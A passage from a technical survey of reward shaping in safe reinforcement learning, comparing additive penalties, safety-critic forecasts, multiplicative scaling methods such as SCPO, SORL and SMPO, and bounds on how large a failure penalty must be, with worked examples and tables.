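| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 |

A weight of 0.1 works for the Ant, which keeps most of its reward. With the same weight, the HalfCheetah earns no reward, and the Swimmer earns less than before but still exceeds the limit. None of the weights brings the Humanoid within the limit.

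The range of usable cost weights can also be narrow. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot maximised reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that crosses a simulated city and earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. On the larger map, the agent learned to reach the goal when there was no penalty for violations, but penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 per violation all left it with a return of zero, probably because it incurred many penalties before it first reached the distant goal. On a smaller map, raising the penalty tenfold only cut violations from about 112 to 99.

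Some of the trouble may come from the learning algorithm. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) tested SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that choose actions by maximising a learned value. On 24 versions of robot navigation tasks with obstacles, both typically earned high task reward only when the cost hardly affected them. The researchers attribute this to errors in the learned value, which distort the reward and cost terms unequally. An agent can then behave as though $\lambda$ were higher or lower than the designer intended. Their own algorithm, whose policy update does not maximise the learned value, did better. For a version with a changing cost weight, they train separate critics for reward and cost.

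### Subtracting the forecast once or at every step

The penalised value $V_r - \lambda V_c$ includes a forecast of cost even when the reward includes only observed cost, so "subtracting the critic's forecast" can describe two different methods.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) uses a "penalty critic" to subtract future cost from the return used to update the policy. It replaces the return $G_t$ with $G_t - \alpha G_t^C$, where $G_t^C$ is the discounted cost from step $t$ onward and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. With equal discount factors, this equals the return of $r - \alpha c$, so each violation counts once.

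The other method subtracts the forecast from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\,Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The agent then adds up these rewards over the episode. Each forecast is a sum of future costs, so a single violation enters the total many times.

Suppose a violation with a cost of 1 is certain to occur at step $n$ and nothing else goes wrong. The plain penalty lowers the return from step 0 by $\lambda\gamma^n$. A correct total-cost critic outputs $\gamma_c^{\,n-t}$ at each step $t$ up to $n$ and 0 afterwards, so subtracting its forecast lowers the return by $\lambda w_n$, where

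$$w_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^t\,\gamma_c^{\,n-t} = \gamma^n\sum_{j=0}^{n}\left(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma}\right)^j.$$

If the discount factors are equal, every term in the last sum is 1 and

$$w_n = (n+1)\,\gamma^n.$$

A violation at step 100 therefore counts 101 times as much as under the plain penalty. If $\gamma_c$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma_c/\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, this limit is 11.

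The same weights apply when violations are uncertain or a run has several. For a fixed policy and a correct critic, the total penalty is $\lambda\sum_n w_n\,\mathbb{E}[c_n]$. The table shows how much one violation lowers the return from step 0 when $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Step of the violation | Plain penalty | Forecast, $\gamma_c = 0.99$ | Forecast, $\gamma_c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
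| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 17.2 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 30.9 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37.0 | 4.0 |

Some practitioners set $\gamma_c$ above $\gamma$ to give safety priority, which makes the effect stronger. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_c = 0.999$, a violation at step 100 counts about 164 times as much as it would under the plain penalty.

### The shaping formula in RADPO

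RADPO, the method of Simsir and colleagues, subtracts a forecast at every step:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \beta\,\lambda\,V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $V$ is the first-violation critic, $\beta$ is a fixed coefficient for each task, and $\lambda$ rises or falls with the costs measured in recent episodes. The penalty uses the forecast for the next state, which shifts the count by one step. With equal discount factors, a single violation at step $n$ has weight $n\gamma^{n-1}$, which is again about 37 at step 100. With RADPO's discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9, the limit of 11 applies, relative to a plain penalty that is also shifted by one step.

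They prove that the accumulated penalty limits future cost from above. Write $G$ for the accumulated forecast before multiplication by $\beta\lambda$:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k+1})\right].$$

If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$ and the discount factor $\delta$ applied to cost is no larger than $\gamma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\delta^k c_{t+k}\right] \le \mathbb{E}[c_t] + c_{\max}\,\delta\,G.$$

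The forecast in any state is at least the probability of a violation at that step, because the critic's target includes the current violation in full and the rest of the target cannot be negative. The discounted sum of the forecasts is therefore at least the expected discounted number of future violations, and multiplying it by $c_{\max}$ gives an upper bound on their expected cost. So a policy with a small accumulated penalty must have a small expected future cost.

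The term $\mathbb{E}[c_t]$ is separate because the penalty starts from the next state and leaves out the cost of the current step. This omission matters when an action causes harm immediately. In the route example, the episode ends after the agent's one choice, so the RADPO penalty would be zero for both routes and the agent would take the shortcut.

A corollary shows how closely the accumulated forecast follows the number of violations, even though the critic predicts only the next one. Let $D$ be the discounted number of violations after the current step, with the next step counted in full. If $\gamma_c < \gamma$, then

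$$D \le G \le \frac{D}{1-\gamma_c/\gamma}.$$

In the earlier example run, with violations at steps 2 and 5, $D$ is 1.95 and $G$ is 4.52, well below its upper limit of about 21.5. The gap of 2.57 between them comes entirely from safe steps that precede a violation. With a total-cost critic, $G$ would be 5.90, because the critic's forecasts before step 2 include both violations.

These results assume a fixed policy and an exact critic. RADPO has neither in practice, and Simsir and colleagues do not claim that the method as a whole keeps cost within the budget. The upper bound is also loose, because a large $G$ may come from a policy that spends a long time approaching a few violations.

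### What early warning buys

An agent with an exact value function would need no separate forecast, so the advantage of one lies in learning from limited data.

A forecast can reduce noise in the penalty. On the shortcut with $\lambda = 40$, the plain penalty is 40 on one trip in ten and 0 on the others, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. Subtracting a correct forecast once per trip gives a penalty of 4 every time. Achiam and colleagues observed a related benefit when they added a learned probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost in their constraint. This smoothed out a sparse signal and gave them a safety margin, which almost entirely made up for their method's approximation errors.

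Predicting cost can also keep an agent from forgetting past failures. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that an agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, kept returning to catastrophes it had already learned to avoid. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the replay buffer, and the network gradually forgets them. A large negative reward does not help, because it disappears along with those examples.

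Their remedy is a separate "fear model" that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm permanently stores the preceding states in a danger buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the predicted probability from its learning target at every step. In a toy task where reward rises towards the edge of a cliff, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary agent still fell occasionally. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

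Lipton and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, at first with too short a warning window. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the more successful runs, its predictions often fell between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. They settled on a window of 20 moves. A longer window also counts each catastrophe more times, since the penalty applies at every step of the window.

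Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much this penalty can reduce task reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. The cliff task used $\lambda = 40$, so the limit is uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches 2.5%, because the average reward cannot fall by more than 1. The result is most reassuring when a good policy almost never passes near danger, and less so in places like a crowded warehouse, where it may have to.

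### Why the safety weight needs retuning

Repeated counting changes the meaning of $\lambda$. Suppose both routes in the example take the same time, the reward and any violation both occur at the last step, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose also that the critic is accurate and takes the chosen action as input. The table gives the weight at which the agent switches to the detour.

| Step of the reward and possible violation | Plain penalty | Forecast, $\gamma_c = 0.99$ | Forecast, $\gamma_c = 0.9$ |
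|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Under the plain penalty, $\lambda$ is always the number of points deducted for one violation. A designer who sets it to 20 accepts that the agent will take the shortcut, which then scores 8 against 6 for the detour. With the same $\lambda$, subtracting the forecast at every step makes the agent reject the shortcut in every row of the table. With equal discount factors and a violation at step 20, the shortcut's score falls to −32 before discounting.

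Dividing $\lambda$ by a constant only partly corrects this. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, dividing by 11 restores roughly the intended penalty for violations more than about 50 steps away, but reduces the penalty for an immediate violation to an eleventh of what it should be. With equal discount factors, no constant works, because the excess keeps growing with distance. Adapting $\lambda$ to measured cost, as RADPO does, can correct the average penalty, but it still scales near and distant violations by the same number. RADPO also needs a separate $\beta$ for each task, ranging from 0.025 for the Swimmer to 2.4 for the Humanoid.

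Counting the same predicted collision at every step can even favor an earlier accident. In the braking example, the car can no longer avoid a collision fourteen steps ahead. If the episode ends on impact, the plain penalty lowers the return by $0.87\lambda$ for a collision at that distance and by $\lambda$ for an immediate one, so delaying the collision gives a higher return. Subtracting a forecast at every step, with $\gamma_c = 0.9$, lowers the return by $7.3\lambda$ for the later collision and by $\lambda$ for the immediate one. The agent then gets a higher return by hitting the pedestrian sooner, unless the task reward outweighs the difference. Potential-based shaping avoids the repeated counting by adding only changes in the forecast to the reward.

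Errors in the critic add up in the same way. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a predicted cost that is too high by 0.01 in every state adds a total discounted penalty of $\lambda$ over a long episode, as much as one immediate violation. An agent that can end the episode early can avoid this penalty, so a small constant error may teach it to quit before finishing the task.

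## Scaling the reward down when predicted risk is high

Multiplicative shaping multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls as predicted risk rises. The deduction is a share of the reward instead of a fixed number of points, so the same setting works whether a delivery earns 10 points or 1,000. However, scaling has no effect on a dangerous step with zero reward, and it reduces the penalty for one with a negative reward. SCPO, SORL and SMPO each use a different factor, and the differences matter most when some rewards are negative.

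### Multiplying by the chance of staying safe

Mhamed and Gu argue that reward earned by breaking the safety limit should not count. Their method, SCPO, trains the agent on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a)\,P(s,a)^k,$$

where $P$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that the episode stays within the budget, and the designer chooses the power $k$. An action that is certain to break the budget earns nothing, while a completely safe action keeps its full reward.

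At $k=1$, the formula is equivalent to counting reward only in safe episodes. Let $F$ be 1 if an episode stays within the budget and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\,P(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

To see why, take all the episodes that pass through a certain state and action. They all collect the same reward $r$, and a fraction $P$ of them end within the budget. Counting the reward only in those episodes gives an average of $rP$, and adding up the steps gives the equation. On the shortcut, for example, 90 of every 100 trips end within the budget and count for 10 each, so the average over all trips is 9. *SB-TRPO* evaluates trained policies with almost the same quantity, using a budget of zero, and calls it "safe reward".

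However, an agent trained with $k=1$ will still take a large risk for a large enough reward. In an example from Mhamed and Gu, one action has a reward of 200 but breaks the limit half the time, and another has a reward of 20 and is always safe. At $k=1$, the risky action's reward is scaled down to 100, which is still more than 20. The table shows how higher powers change the comparison. The last column replaces the safe action with one that stays within the limit only 70% of the time, as in their second example.

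| Power $k$ | Risky action (50% safe) | Alternative (always safe) | Alternative (70% safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 20 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 20 | 0.016 |

The smallest whole-number power that favours the always-safe action is 4. When $k$ is a whole number, $P^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts from the same point would all stay safe, so a higher power is a stricter test of safety.

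In the route example, any violation exceeds the budget, so the shortcut has $P=0.9$. Its scaled reward is 6.56 at $k=4$ and 5.90 at $k=5$, so the agent switches to the detour at $k=5$. Doubling both rewards would leave this threshold unchanged, whereas the additive weight would have to rise from 40 to 80. But if the shortcut caused a violation in only 1% of trips, the agent would not switch until $k=51$. For small risks, the deduction is roughly $k$ times the reward times the risk, so a very high $k$ is needed to deter rare violations.

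When no policy is fully safe, a very high power $k$ pushes all the scaled rewards toward zero, leaving the agent with nothing to learn from. In the last column of the table, the safer action has the higher scaled reward from $k=7$, and Mhamed and Gu consider $k=8$ the best compromise. At $k=8$, the two scaled rewards differ by only 0.37 points, although the original rewards were 200 and 20.

The scaled reward also treats two actions alike if they have the same chance of staying within the budget, even if one of them leads to far more violations when things go wrong. Mhamed and Gu therefore add a cost term:

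$$\tilde r = r\,P^k - \beta\,(1-P^k)\,c.$$

The cost term vanishes when the agent is certain to stay within the budget. When $P=0$ everywhere, the formula reduces to $-\beta c$, and the agent learns to reduce its violations. This matters early in training, when SCPO's pessimistic critic cancels almost all task reward. Mhamed and Gu used values of $k$ from 2 to 5 and values of $\beta$ from 0 to 15 across five tasks. They write that $k=0$ turns $\beta$ into an ordinary safety weight, but in this formula $P^0=1$ removes the cost term. Their statement holds for a version in their appendix that subtracts $\beta c$ in full.

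A more serious weakness is that the formula discourages risk only through rewards the agent earns before the risk has passed. Mhamed and Gu state a theorem that, as $k$ grows without limit, the policy with the highest scaled return never breaks the budget. A two-step version of the route example contradicts it. Suppose the risk comes at the first step and the reward at the second. An agent that takes the shortcut and survives the first step is then completely safe, so $P=1$ and it receives the full 10. The shortcut's expected scaled return is therefore $0.9\times10=9$ for every $k$, and the agent never switches to the detour. Similarly, a delivery robot that earns nothing until it reaches the shelf would get little early warning from the formula.

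### Separate formulas for positive and negative rewards

Honari and colleagues use two formulas in their method, SORL:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases}(1-\lambda Q)\,r & \text{if } r\ge 0,\\ \lambda Q\,r & \text{if } r<0.\end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is the safety critic's discounted chance of failure. As $Q$ rises, a positive reward shrinks and a negative reward grows more negative. Once $\lambda Q$ exceeds 1, a positive reward becomes a penalty. For example, with $\lambda=4$ and $Q=0.5$, a reward of 10 becomes −10.

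If the step ends in a violation, the agent receives $-C$ instead of the scaled reward. Without this penalty, a violation might reduce the agent's return very little. Scaling with $\lambda\le1$ never makes a positive reward negative, so the agent would lose only the reward at that step and any rewards it could have earned later. The printed definition also gives the agent $-C$ for entering an irrecoverable state, but the algorithm applies the penalty only to actual violations, presumably because it can't recognise an irrecoverable state directly.

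In the route example, with a critic output of 0.1 for the shortcut, the scaled reward is $10-\lambda$. The agent therefore switches to the detour just above $\lambda=4$, if the failure penalty is left aside. With the penalty, the shortcut is worth

$$0.9\,(10-\lambda) - 0.1\,C.$$

The agent switches when the penalty exceeds 21 at $\lambda=1$, or 30 at $\lambda=0$. In the two-step version, where scaling alone fails, the penalty still works because the agent receives $-C$ whenever the shortcut goes wrong. Because the penalty needed depends on $\lambda$, the two parameters have to be set together. Honari and colleagues derive a condition on them that is meant to make every safe action worth more than every unsafe one.

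### An exponential weight near the budget

The factors in SCPO and SORL reduce the reward at any level of risk. Zhang and Guo want to leave it almost untouched until the agent is about to exceed its budget. Let $x$ be the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's forecast of future cost. Their ideal rule keeps the original reward if $x\le d$ and otherwise replaces it with a large negative number, $-N$. This rule has a sudden jump, so it gives no gradient to learn from. Their method, SMPO, approximates it by multiplying the reward by a smooth weight:

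$$w(x) = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\left(1-b^{\,x-d}\right),\qquad b>1.$$

The weight is 1 when $x=0$ and 0 when $x=d$, and then quickly becomes negative. The base $b$ controls how sharply it falls. With a budget of 25, it takes these values:

| Estimated total cost | $b=2$ | $b=3$ | $b=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | −3 | −8 | −15 |
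| 30 | −31 | −242 | −1,023 |

Zhang and Guo use $b=3$. In their tests, a higher base kept costs closer to the budget but earned slightly less reward.

The exponential makes the method sensitive to the units of cost. If each violation costs 10 instead of 1 and the budget is 250 instead of 25, the safety requirement is the same, but going one violation over the budget gives a weight of about −59,000 instead of −2. The weight can also become extremely negative because the forecast is capped but the cost so far is not. With the final budget of 25, an agent with a cost of 40 so far and a forecast of 5 more has a weight of about −3.5 billion. A few steps like this could dominate an update unless the training code rescales or clips them. The budget starts at twice its final value, which makes such weights less likely early in training.

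In the route example, the budget of 0.05 is so small that the weight is nearly linear in the expected cost. The shortcut's expected cost of 0.1 gives it a weight of −1.06, which turns its reward of 10 into −10.6, so the agent takes the detour.

### Letting the policy change its own weight

The predicted risk depends on the agent's later actions, so changing the policy also changes the factor that scales earlier rewards. SCPO's algorithm does not account for this effect and treats each scaled reward as fixed during the policy update.

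This can remove the incentive to be safe. Suppose an agent earns 10 at the first step whatever it does. At the second step it chooses between a safe action and a risky one, neither of which earns a reward. At $k=1$, the agent's true objective is 10 times the chance of staying safe, so it should choose the safe action. However, both actions at the second step have a scaled reward of 0, so an algorithm that treats rewards as fixed won't favor either. SCPO's cost term would favor the safe action, but Mhamed and Gu turned this term off by setting $\beta=0$ in two of their five tasks.

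SMPO includes the missing effect. Write $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which shows how a small change in them affects a quantity. The policy update in SMPO is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big(w(x_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + w'(x_t)\,\nabla Q_c(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right].$$

The first term makes actions with a high scaled reward more likely. The second term is new, and because the slope $w'$ is always negative, it changes the policy to lower the forecast cost when the reward is positive. Its strength depends on how close the agent is to the budget. With $b=3$, the slope is about −0.005 at an estimated total cost of 20, −0.37 at 24 and −1.1 at 25.

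Zhang and Guo estimate the last gradient by looking one step ahead:

$$\nabla Q_c(s_t,a_t) \approx \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s_{t+1},a')\,\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\right].$$

In the example, this makes the risky action at the second step less likely. But if the risky choice came at the third step, with no reward at the second, the correction would not affect it. An exact gradient would include the policy's choices at every later step.

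As printed, the first term credits each action only with the reward at the same step, while a standard policy gradient also credits it with later rewards. SMPO builds on PPO, a standard algorithm that counts later rewards, so its code may differ from the equation.

When Zhang and Guo removed the second term in two navigation tasks, reward rose much more slowly and varied more between runs. This suggests that the term speeds up learning, although they ran each version only three times.

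### Negative rewards

Many tasks include negative rewards, such as a small penalty for each step or for using energy. The table shows what each formula does to rewards of +1 and −1. In the dangerous case, SCPO has a 50% chance of staying within the budget and $k=4$, SORL has a predicted risk of 0.5 and $\lambda=4$, and SMPO has an estimated total cost of 27 with a budget of 25 and $b=3$. The table leaves out SCPO's cost term and SORL's failure penalty.

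| Method | +1, no risk | +1, dangerous | −1, no risk | −1, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPO | 1 | 0.06 | −1 | −0.06 |
| SORL | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| SMPO | 1 | −8 | −1 | 8 |

All three formulas discourage risky behavior when the reward is positive, but each has a different fault when the reward is negative. The consequences described here follow from the formulas, but how much they affect a trained agent depends on the task.

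When rewards are negative, SCPO can make dangerous actions more attractive, because it scales penalties towards zero. Suppose the shortcut uses more energy than the detour, so that their rewards are −10 and −6. The detour now has the higher reward and is also safer. At $k=5$, however, the shortcut's scaled reward is −5.9, so the agent prefers it. Mhamed and Gu avoid this problem by assuming that all rewards are at least zero.

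*SB-TRPO* reports results that show the same effect. Its "safe reward" replaces the return of an unsafe episode with 0, which raises the average if that return was negative. CPPO-PID, one of the comparison methods, had an average reward of −3.4 in a task where a robot pushes a box. Its safe reward was higher, at −2.7, because about a fifth of its episodes included a violation.

SORL penalises danger in both cases, but it removes penalties where there is no predicted risk. A penalty of −1 per step normally encourages a robot to hurry. If the predicted risk is zero, that penalty becomes zero, so a route of 100 steps is penalised no more than one of 20, and only discounting still favours the shorter route. Penalties for wasted energy or jerky movement disappear in the same way.

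Erasing penalties can also let a robot collect reward without making progress. According to *SB-TRPO*, Safety Gymnasium's Goal tasks give a dense reward for movement relative to the goal, and the total can be negative if the robot moves away. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for each metre towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre away. Moving a metre forward and a metre back should give a total of zero. With SORL's formula and zero predicted risk, the robot loses nothing on the way back, so each round trip adds 1 point, and the robot may get more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

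Multiplying negative rewards by $1+\lambda Q$ instead of $\lambda Q$ would prevent both problems. It would leave them unchanged where there is no risk and enlarge them where there is risk.

In SMPO, the weight is negative once the estimated cost exceeds the budget, so it turns a negative reward into a positive one. At an estimated total cost of 27, a penalty of −1 becomes a reward of 8, and at 30 it becomes 242, so the reward for bad performance grows as the agent goes further over the budget. If the cost so far has already passed the budget, the weight stays negative for the rest of the episode because that cost cannot fall. In a Goal task, the robot would then lose points for approaching the goal and gain them for moving away. The new gradient term also reverses when the reward is negative, making costly actions more likely. The ideal rule would avoid these problems because it replaces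 the reward with $-N$ whatever its sign. They come from approximating that rule with a multiplication, which Zhang and Guo describe only for positive rewards.

The problem also arises in *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024), a related robotics method that uses current violations instead of predicted ones. *CaT* turns each violation into a probability $\delta$ that the agent's future rewards end. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the reward at that step by $1-\delta$ and gives later rewards less weight. The method assumes that rewards are at least zero.

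In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They point out that the factor weakens penalties, such as those for power use, exactly when a violation occurs. If the constraint is strict enough to set $\delta=1$, the penalties disappear. They therefore turn each penalty into a bounded reward that is never negative. For instance, smooth movement might earn 1 and jerky movement 0.2, instead of 0 and −0.8. A violation that halves these rewards to 0.5 and 0.1 lowers both but still leaves smooth movement with the higher reward.

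### Adding a constant to every reward

Mhamed and Gu handle negative rewards by adding a constant, between 0 and 1.5, that is large enough to make every reward at least zero. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a walking robot with the method from *CaT*, adds a bonus of 0.5 at each step and raises any total that is still negative to 0. Slightly bad and very bad steps therefore get the same reward if both totals were negative.

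Adding a constant to the reward changes how cautious the agent is, because the factor scales the constant too. In the route example, adding 10 to both rewards makes them 20 and 16, and the agent switches to the detour at $k=3$ instead of $k=5$. A designer who changes the constant therefore has to choose $k$ again.

The constant also favours longer episodes. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 at every step. Its total is −10 if it arrives after 20 steps and −90 if it arrives after 100. With a constant of 1.5, it earns 0.5 at each step instead, and the totals become 20 and 60. Without discounting, the slow route is now better, even if both are completely safe. This probably had little effect in Mhamed and Gu's experiments. They list a varying episode length only for CartSafe, where a cart balances a pole, and they used a constant of 0 there.

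*DERAIL* (2020) demonstrates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep alternating if every reward is +1 and end the episode at once if every reward is −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same pattern in agents that learn from demonstrations. With only positive rewards, the agents failed every task and always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where there were other ways to end it, the agents sometimes stopped early without succeeding.

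Leaving rewards negative is therefore risky if a violation ends the episode. An agent that loses points at every step may learn to crash to stop the losses. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) suggests either a bonus for each step the agent survives or a penalty for ending the episode early. SORL uses a penalty, which is important in the experiments by Honari and colleagues because they end each episode at the first violation and removed the survival bonuses from their tasks.

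The bounded rewards that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use add to the total at every step, so they can also favour delay if the agent controls when the episode ends. One solution is to keep adding the constant after a successful finish until the time limit. If the limit in the example is 100 steps, the robot that arrives after 20 steps would receive 1.5 for each of the remaining 80. Its total would be 140, against 60 for the slow route, which restores the original difference of 80 points.

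## Choosing how large the penalty must be

If the fixed penalty for reaching an unsafe state is too small, the agent may earn more by occasionally reaching one, and if it is too large, training can fail. When the environment has no randomness and the agent can always stay safe, some finite penalty is large enough to make every optimal policy safe. When actions carry small random risks, the penalty needed grows as the risk shrinks, so no single value is large enough for every case.

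### The bound for deterministic environments

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty $C$ for their method, SMBPO, which trains the agent partly on short runs simulated by a learned model. They assume that each action in a given state always has the same result, that task rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H$ steps. After the violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives $-C$ at every later step.

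The derivation compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties start, which gives a return of

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^H\,\frac{r_{\max}+C}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the value of earning $r_{\max}$ forever, and the second accounts for the switch from $r_{\max}$ to $-C$ at step $H$.

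After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, so its return is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the unsafe return to be lower than this and rearranging gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

With no delay ($H=0$), the condition is $C>-r_{\min}$, so each step in the unsafe state must earn less than the lowest task reward. A delay raises the minimum penalty because discounting reduces the penalty's effect on the value of the decision that caused it. The table gives the minimum penalty for rewards between −1 and 1.

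| Discount factor | Delay $H$ | Penalty at every later step, $C$ | Equivalent single penalty, $C/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 1.2 | 121 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.5 | 446 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75,000 | 753,000 |

The last column matters because many environments end the episode at the first violation, so a single penalty has to replace all the later ones. SMBPO does this by giving every unsafe state a value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting 1.2 once and ending the episode gives almost no protection. In the top row, an unsafe run could still return about 8.5, while the worst safe run returns −100. A single penalty of 121 lowers the unsafe run's return to −100 as well.

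The proof contains an off-by-one error. Thomas and colleagues count $H$ from the irrecoverable state, but the return of the unsafe action starts one step earlier, at the action that leads to that state. Replacing $H$ with $H+1$ corrects the bound and raises the first value from 1.21 to 1.23.

The true delay is usually unknown. Thomas and colleagues use $H=10$, which is also the length of their simulated runs, and update $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. Their guarantee extends to a learned model if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, the agent judges each action by the worst state in that set, and at least one action still has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. In practice, the algorithm averages over several models instead, because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

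### When a larger penalty does no harm

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about a single penalty $K$ for reaching failure. If $K$ exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from any state where this is possible, and earns the highest task reward a safe policy can. Increasing $K$ further changes nothing, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

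If all rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, their threshold becomes

$$K^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^H}\left[r_{\max}\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state where safety is still possible. For the top row of the table, the worst case is $V_{\min}=-100$, which gives a threshold of about 124. This is slightly above 121 because of the counting error and because this penalty is added to the task reward instead of replacing it. If the designer knows that the best safe policy never earns less than 0, the threshold falls to about 14.

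The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and an upper limit on the delay before failure. The agent must start in a state where it can still stay safe, and training must find an optimal policy. Some smooth models of physical systems break the condition on delay. In a model of a pendulum, for example, a pendulum barely past the point where its motor can right it may take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues note that real systems often behave differently. The theorem also covers only a budget of zero.

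In practice, a larger penalty can make learning harder. Massiani and colleagues warn that it may cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. In the bottom row of the table, for example, a single penalty is 753,000, while the task's total return lies between −10 and 10. An error of 0.01% in the learned value of failure is then about 75 points, several times the whole range of task returns. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ at different values, larger ones led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the value function.

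### Reducing the penalty needed

The discount factor affects the threshold in two opposing ways. A low value shrinks a delayed penalty, while a high value increases the total amount of task reward that the penalty must outweigh. For the fourteen-step delay in the braking example and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound of Thomas and colleagues gives these single penalties:

| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
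|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single penalty | 222 | 77 | 62 | 130 | 1,028 |

Massiani and colleagues find the same pattern for a robot driving on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per second while falling off. If it needs five seconds to cross the shelf and the discount halves rewards about every 0.7 seconds, a one-second fall requires a penalty of 4.4, a two-second fall 13.7, and a five-second fall 295. They conclude that when one unsafe state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

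The required penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed the threshold for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts beyond radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. When they rewarded only reaching the target position at zero speed, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded closeness to the target position at any speed, the threshold was 111, because the satellite could earn reward on its way to failure. When they instead penalised high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136, because the task reward then penalised some safe states.

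A safety critic can reduce the required penalty by applying it closer to the mistake. In the earlier example, with a delay of 100 steps and $\gamma=0.9$, a single penalty must be 753,000. Subtracting an accurate forecast of the violation at every step, with the same discount factor, counts the violation 101 times and reduces the required weight to about 7,500. A detector that recognised the irrecoverable state immediately and ended the episode there would need a penalty of only about 10. But the theorem allows an early penalty only if it never applies to a policy that stays safe. If the critic gives false alarms, a larger weight also increases the penalty on safe behaviour.

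### Agents that keep acting at random

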